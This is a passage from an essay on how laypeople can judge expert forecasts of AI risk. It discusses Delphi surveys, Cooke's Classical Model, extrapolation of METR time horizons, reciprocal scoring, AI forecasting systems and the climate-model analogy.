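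The survey by Saeri and colleagues has this problem because it used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. In the second and third rounds, participants also saw each other's reasons, and their own earlier answers were already filled in. Some may have changed their minds because they tested other people's reasons and found them good, while others may simply have moved towards the majority. Only the first kind of change would add evidence, and the final averages don't distinguish between the two. Even after three rounds, participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so a listener had no consensus to follow on that question.

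Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics agreed that AI would very probably surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. They would presumably have welcomed a good reason to reject this, so their agreement counts for more than another concerned participant's would. But both sides could have relied on the same mistaken evidence.

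### Trusting science where little is settled

Grundmann thinks that agreement among experts is an excellent guide to the truth, but a novice can't use it without first knowing who the experts are. His solution is to start with the institution of science. Laypeople can treat its members as experts in a minimal sense, and then follow the consensus among them. He lists six standards by which science selects its members when it works well:

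- only people with training or talent can join
- no position, identity or method is excluded
- members compete strongly and openly
- science rewards critical thinking, rigour and commitment
- research aims at truth and is independent of outside interests
- the ruling standard is agreement among independent judges

If laypeople discover that a scientific field has violated one of these standards, they should stop trusting its scientists. Grundmann's examples include race theory in Nazi Germany and Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists.

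AI research meets some of these standards better than others. It attracts talented people and competition is intense, but companies keep part of their work secret and have a large stake in the results. Even if the field met every standard, that wouldn't be enough for forecasts of 2100, because open criticism usually eliminates bad ideas by showing that they fail some test, and there is no test for those forecasts yet.

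The solution also assumes that a layperson can identify the relevant scientific community. For nitrogen oxides, it was the people who study their effects on health, and Köhler's title of professor didn't make him one of them. For AI risk, it could be machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI safety, or economists and historians who study how technology spreads. These groups may give different estimates, so the layperson's choice of community could determine which estimate they accept.

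Laypeople therefore can't yet use Grundmann's method, which relies on scientific consensus, to find out who is reliable about the risk in 2100. Someone may still be reliable about it. The method works better for questions about what present systems can do, where researchers can repeat each other's tests.

### Does expert authority depend on public trust?

One response to these difficulties is to give up the idea that expertise exists independently of who trusts whom. In 2025, the philosophy journal *Diametros* printed an exchange on this question that began with *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023), which had first appeared online. The paper's main case is a disagreement from September 2021. The committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12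 to 15 because it considered the medical benefit too small and the possible harms too uncertain, while American health officials recommended them.

Giubilini and colleagues argue that Goldman's five signs would have been little use to a parent, because both groups had good credentials, similar records and expert supporters, and few parents could assess the arguments. Giubilini and colleagues therefore tie expertise on matters of public interest to public trust. They define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information. They say that knowing the truth usually contributes to this authority but isn't necessary for it. They want experts to earn trust by admitting uncertainty and disagreement, and by saying which parts of their advice depend on values.

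Watson, who holds that authority concerns what people ought to believe, asks how many people would have to trust someone to make that person an expert. He also asks whether creationists and evolutionary biologists would both have authority if large parts of the public trusted them equally. Similarly, if one country trusted the AI forecasters who say 0.12% and another trusted those who say 20%, both groups would have authority in Giubilini and colleagues' sense, though at most one could be about right.

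Watson also denies that openness can settle a factual dispute. Even if the American officials had been perfectly humble and honest and the British committee arrogant and dishonest, that wouldn't have shown that the vaccine was safe for children. Openness doesn't always produce trust either. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers mistook normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. And charlatans can imitate any sign of trustworthiness, including humility.

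Watson has the better account of what an expert is, but Giubilini and colleagues are right that the signs of expertise often fail when well-qualified people disagree. Watson largely accepts this, so he advises suspending judgment when specialists disagree. A parent can suspend judgment about a vaccine's safety but still has to decide whether to vaccinate the child. Governments are in the same position with AI. Openness can help even though it doesn't show who is right, because a forecaster who states her assumptions and uncertainty makes it easier to see which decisions depend on her being right.

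Both sides look beyond the individual expert. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. Watson suggests that laypeople rely on experts they already know in neighbouring fields, as members of a hospital team rely on each other and on procedures for catching mistakes. For example, someone could ask a good statistician they know whether a forecaster of AI has tested her model on data she didn't use to build it. The statistician could recognise a method that nobody has properly tested, even without an opinion about AI in 2100.

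## Can a tested method replace a track record?

A forecaster with no record on distant questions might still use a method that has a good record elsewhere. The argument has three steps:

1. A method did well on cases with known answers.
2. A forecaster applies the same method to a new case.
3. The new forecast therefore deserves some of the trust that the method has earned.

Goldman argues that novices can trust people trained by a proven expert, because the trainees probably have similar information and methods. A novice could therefore trust a young astronomer who has never predicted an eclipse but was trained by a proven one. Goldman adds that some experts teach better than others or certify pupils more strictly, so a novice should also find out about the training.

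In a passage from his 1999 book that Olsson quotes, Goldman is more cautious about methods. He says a method's good record may be partly due to accidental features of the cases, so we should judge the method by how it would perform across a range of possible applications. He thinks we can't settle that by direct observation and need theory combined with background evidence.

For a forecast about AI to inherit trust from a method, five conditions have to hold:

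- The forecaster fixed the method in advance. "Weigh the evidence carefully" doesn't qualify, because it could lead to any answer.
- There were enough separate test cases to rule out luck.
- Nobody adjusted the method to fit those cases.
- The new case resembles the test cases in whatever affects the method's accuracy.
- The forecaster applies the method faithfully, even when its answer looks wrong.

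The fourth condition is a form of the generality problem, and forecasts about AI in 2100 have the most trouble meeting it.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which he developed in the late 1980s, tests experts before combining their judgments. Each expert answers the questions under study as well as "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The truth should fall below the low number 5% of the time, below the middle number 50% of the time, and below the high number 95% of the time.

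Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives formulas for the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score compares these expected shares, *p*, with the shares *s* of true answers that actually fell in each interval. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

adding up over the four intervals. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so 1 is best. The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

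Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. Experts get weight in proportion to the product, and those with calibration below a cut-off get none.

Suppose Hugo and Ines answer 20 seed questions, each with a plausible range from 0 to 100. For simplicity, Hugo always answers 40, 50 and 60, and Ines always answers 45, 50 and 55.

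| | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 1.15 | 0.011 |

Ines's ranges are half as wide as Hugo's, but the truth falls outside them eight times in 20 instead of the expected two. Hugo therefore gets over 100 times as much weight as she does.

Such overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

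The obvious test of the model is to compare its weighted combination with one that treats all experts equally. But the early comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results, an objection repeated in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that the weighted combination did better in 32 of 33 studies when they scored it on the questions used to set the weights, but in 26 when they scored it on questions they had held back.

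*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports the largest test, which covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions, scored the weighted combination on the rest, and repeated this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Weighting the experts did better than treating them equally in 42 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million times. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the weighted combinations were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones. They also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from each other much more than the shuffled ones did, so the differences between them weren't just luck.

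This is good evidence for the method in the fields where it has been used, which include nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. But the evidence covers only seed questions. Colson and Cooke point out that researchers can seldom observe the answers to a study's main questions, which is why they ask experts. Researchers therefore have to assume that the weights suit those questions too.

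The small number of seed questions is another limit. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while most studies have ten or twenty seed questions. Seed questions also provide less information when they are related. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent ones.

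Seed questions about AI benchmarks would probably be related too, as the XPT's were. Calleo shows that related questions make well-calibrated experts look worse than they are. An expert surprised only by the Minerva model could miss several benchmark questions and lose nearly all their weight.

### Extending a trend

Extending a trend is the easiest method to specify in advance, and it did better than individual forecasters in the XPT. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a software task AI can complete, provide a newer test of this method. The measurements below use a success rate of 50%, not the 80% in LEAP's survey.

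We can fit a trend to two early measurements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give four minutes for GPT-4. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 23.4 months later, in February 2025. Going from four minutes to 60 takes 3.9 doublings, or one every six months. If that continued, the best time horizon *t* months after February 2025 would be

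60 × 2^(*t*/6) minutes

The table compares this prediction with three later models. The measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for GPT-5, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* for Claude Opus 4.5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Months after February 2025 | Predicted | Measured | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
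| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 hours | about 5 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.7 hours | about 12 hours | 6.4 hours |

The trend did far better than assuming no change, which would have meant predicting one hour each time. But its error grew quickly. It implied that models would reach 12 hours in December 2026, and they got there ten months earlier. METR's early estimate of a doubling every seven months would have been further off. Some of the gap may come from the measurements, because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks. METR also first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a statistical mistake.

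The last column uses the doubling time since 2023 reported in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). It fits better, but the estimate draws on measurements of these same models, so the fit isn't a successful prediction. Only later models can test it, and METR is running out of ways to measure them. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

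A forecast that adjusts a trend by judgment can still be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 held the record. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to a median of 24, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. In February, METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was nearly 15 hours.

A held-out test can also succeed without supporting any forecast. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, hid a fifth of the data at a time, and predicted which tasks the systems would complete. Their model predicted the hidden results better than METR's approach, which is a reason to prefer their estimates of past time horizons. But the model doesn't use release dates, so the test doesn't support a forecast of future horizons. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth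 "entirely empirical". They also found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two are equal steps on METR's graph.

The data also can't show how long the growth will last. METR uses an exponential curve because it fits better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same at first, so a forecaster could pass every test so far with either one. If time horizons level off at 1,000 hours, for example, the S-curve gives 11.9 hours when the exponential gives 12, but only 500 hours when the exponential gives 1,000.

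The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second measure of progress, but it may not be an independent check on METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI, in its own account of the same title, calls extending the index's trend a "naive forecast". Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared flaw in measurement may explain this. Developers pay attention to benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than general ability.

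### Training forecasters and combining their forecasts

People trained in forecasting are the closest real case to Goldman's trainees. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency, gave some of its forecasters under an hour of training in probability. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were roughly 10% better than the others'. Because the project chose whom to train at random, the training very probably caused the improvement.

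However, an average improvement doesn't show that any one graduate is good. Someone whose score improves from 0.30 to 0.27 still does worse than a person who always says 50%. Most of the questions were also about world politics over the next year or less. Teaching people to look up how often similar events have happened may help less when nothing similar has happened.

Combining forecasts has an advantage that no other method here has: part of its benefit is mathematically certain. If *m* is the average of several forecasts *f*, and *y* is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, then

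(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*f* − *y*)² − average of (*f* − *m*)²

The Brier score of the average forecast is therefore always at least as good as the forecasters' average Brier score, and better whenever they disagree. This holds even for questions that nobody will ever score. For example, the average of the 0.12% and 20% estimates of existential catastrophe is about 10%. If there is no catastrophe, this average forecast scores 0.010, while the two estimates score 0.020 on average. If there is a catastrophe, the scores are 0.809 and 0.819.

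So by this measure, someone who has no idea which group to trust does better by averaging the two estimates than by picking one at random. But the guarantee doesn't make the average of 10% accurate. If the true risk is about 0.1%, the average is a hundred times too high, and the sceptics' estimate was much better.

There are also different ways to combine forecasts. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, an equally narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities treats both original ranges as plausible. In a real study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but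 combining their full probability distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200. An organiser who tried both approaches on AI risk and then reported the more plausible result would break the rule that the method must be fixed in advance.

### Rewarding forecasts that never resolve

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. Organisers set up two groups of skilled forecasters who don't communicate, and ask the members of each to predict the other group's median forecast. Whoever comes closest gets the best score. The idea is that if you expect the other group to try to answer correctly, and to be good at it, your best prediction of its median is your own best estimate of the answer.

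Ezra Karger and others proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 and tested it on questions whose answers became known. Forecasters rewarded by this method were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, which is evidence that it can motivate people to think carefully about a question. It can therefore help with questions about 2100, where a payment in 75 years is too distant to motivate forecasters.

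The method works badly for forecasters who know something that the other group doesn't. They could teach the others most, but they also have the strongest reason to keep their views out of their answers. Suppose Wanda has found a serious flaw in a popular argument that AI is safe, and now thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If she expects the other group's median to be 2%, she will get the best score by answering 2%. Organisers can ask for her own opinion separately, but they have no way to reward it.

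A high reciprocal score also shows that a person can predict what informed people think, which Goldman would call knowledge of a secondary question, whereas a good Brier score shows that they can predict events. Both groups could predict each other perfectly and be equally wrong about AI. Reciprocal scores would be evidence about who is reliable only if they correlated with accuracy on questions that resolve, and we would then have to assume that the correlation also holds for questions that don't.

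### AI systems that forecast

An AI system can answer thousands of test questions, which makes it easier to detect modest differences in skill. Bosse and colleagues mention that it is hard to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. If events are independent and each has a true probability of 70%, it takes about 230 of them before a forecaster who says 70% has a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than one who says 60%. Few people will answer that many questions with care.

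With so many answers, researchers can also test individual techniques. Bosse and colleagues had a system break questions into smaller ones before answering. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a statistically significant difference.

The main danger is that a system may already have had access to the answers. A model trained in 2025 was probably trained on reports of the 2024 US election, so its "forecast" of the result would test only its recall. A search restricted to old articles can also reveal answers if a publisher has since updated the text. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 questions, all about events after the models' training data ended. For 130 of them, Lu also collected the news on the day each question opened, so that later edits couldn't reveal the answer. The models did about equally well on these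 and on the other 334, which suggests that leaked answers didn't inflate the scores much.

This precaution limits how far ahead anyone can test the systems. Lu's questions resolved after 38 days on average. To test a model on 25-year forecasts, researchers would have to wait 25 years or train a model only on texts from before, say, 2000. Such a model would know much less than current ones, so its record might be weak evidence of how reliable they are.

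A system's record also applies only to the way the system was used. When Lu asked OpenAI's o3 model for a probability directly, its Brier score was 0.135. The score worsened to 0.199 when Lu gave it the same news articles but asked it to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the result. People who rely on a system's record therefore need to know that its operators haven't changed the model, the instructions or the source of news.

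Asking the same model many times doesn't provide many independent opinions. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to decide how their questions had resolved. A person who checked 100 of the questions found three that nobody could properly resolve. The three agents alone would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions, because they all tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was allowed.

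Researchers have already begun to use such systems on questions unlike those in the tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of language models that give probabilities, then revise them after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The panel's developers first checked it on general yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but they intend it to assess safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. A system could be very good at predicting court rulings and still miss a flaw in such an argument. The system may also have learned from the same public debate about AI risk that divides human forecasters, in which case its estimate adds little independent evidence.

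### What physics adds to climate models

Climate scientists also make forecasts for 2100, though they have no track record of forecasting that far ahead. They test their models on past temperatures and can compare projections made since the 1970s with the warming that followed. Most of those projections were fairly accurate, especially after adjusting for how much carbon dioxide people actually emitted. But this century's climate may move well outside the conditions in those tests.

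Physical theory gives scientists a reason to trust climate models even if the future climate is unlike the recent past. Scientists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and energy is conserved however warm the planet gets. But the models have to approximate how clouds behave, which is one of the main reasons their estimates of future warming differ. Where the physics is less certain, the models' success in past tests is also a weaker guide to how accurate they will be.

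Some people hope that METR's graph will alert the world to AI the way the Keeling Curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, alerted it to climate change. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Keeling Curve shows direct measurements of a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a particular set of tasks. METR's method also has no equivalent of the physics of climate change. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that the method offers no model of how an AI system solves a problem. Using a different formula for how success declines on longer problems gives very similar rankings of AI systems, so the fit to the data doesn't show which formula is right.

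Scaling laws are the closest thing AI forecasting has to a theory. They describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues think these regularities, along with the economics of computer hardware, contain real information about the near future. Scaling laws support a forecast that a larger model will predict text better. But they are patterns in data, and researchers have no agreed explanation of why they hold or where they will stop. No comparable law connects a model's errors in predicting text to unemployment, or to whether people will keep control of AI.

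Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to examine influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as others examine climate models, by attacking their assumptions and comparing their predictions with results. That would expose bad models sooner, but it wouldn't supply the missing theory, so a model that passed would still have less support outside the tested range than a climate model does.

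### Real support, or a choice of test cases?

One view is that a tested method supports a forecast, though less than a direct record would. Someone choosing between a method that has passed hundreds of tests and one that has passed none has an obvious reason to prefer the first. Many methods fail even on easy questions, and it would be strange to ignore those failures when choosing a method for harder ones.

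The opposing view is that someone still has to decide which test cases resemble the question about 2100, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. A forecaster who expects rapid change can point to the success of extrapolating trends in AI benchmarks, while a sceptic can point to hydrogen prices and carbon capture, where forecasters were too optimistic. If each side chooses tests that its own method passes, the results are very little evidence that either method is reliable.

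A calculation shows how both views can be partly right. Suppose a listener considers three possibilities about a method before seeing any tests. If it works in the short run, it has a 90% chance of passing a set of short-run tests, and if it doesn't, it has a 10% chance.

| The method works ... | Before the tests | After one pass | After many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the short and the long run | 20% | 36% | 40% |
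| only in the short run | 30% | 54% | 60% |
| in neither | 50% | 10% | almost 0% |

The first pass nearly doubles the listener's confidence that the method works in the long run, but further passes can never raise it above 40%. Short-run tests can rule out the last possibility, but they can't distinguish between the first two, because a method is equally likely to pass in both cases. A sceptic who started with 2%, 48% and 50% would never go above 4%, even after accepting every result.

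The remaining disagreement is about how likely a method that works in the short run is to work in the long run. More benchmark questions can't settle that, nor can running an AI system on another thousand questions about next month. A theory of why the method works could help if it also explained why the method should keep working as AI changes. Tests over intermediate periods could help too, because a method that works only in the short run should begin to fail over those periods. A forecaster who wants to use such tests should publish the method now, along with its predictions for 2030 and 2035, before anyone knows which methods will prove accurate for those years.
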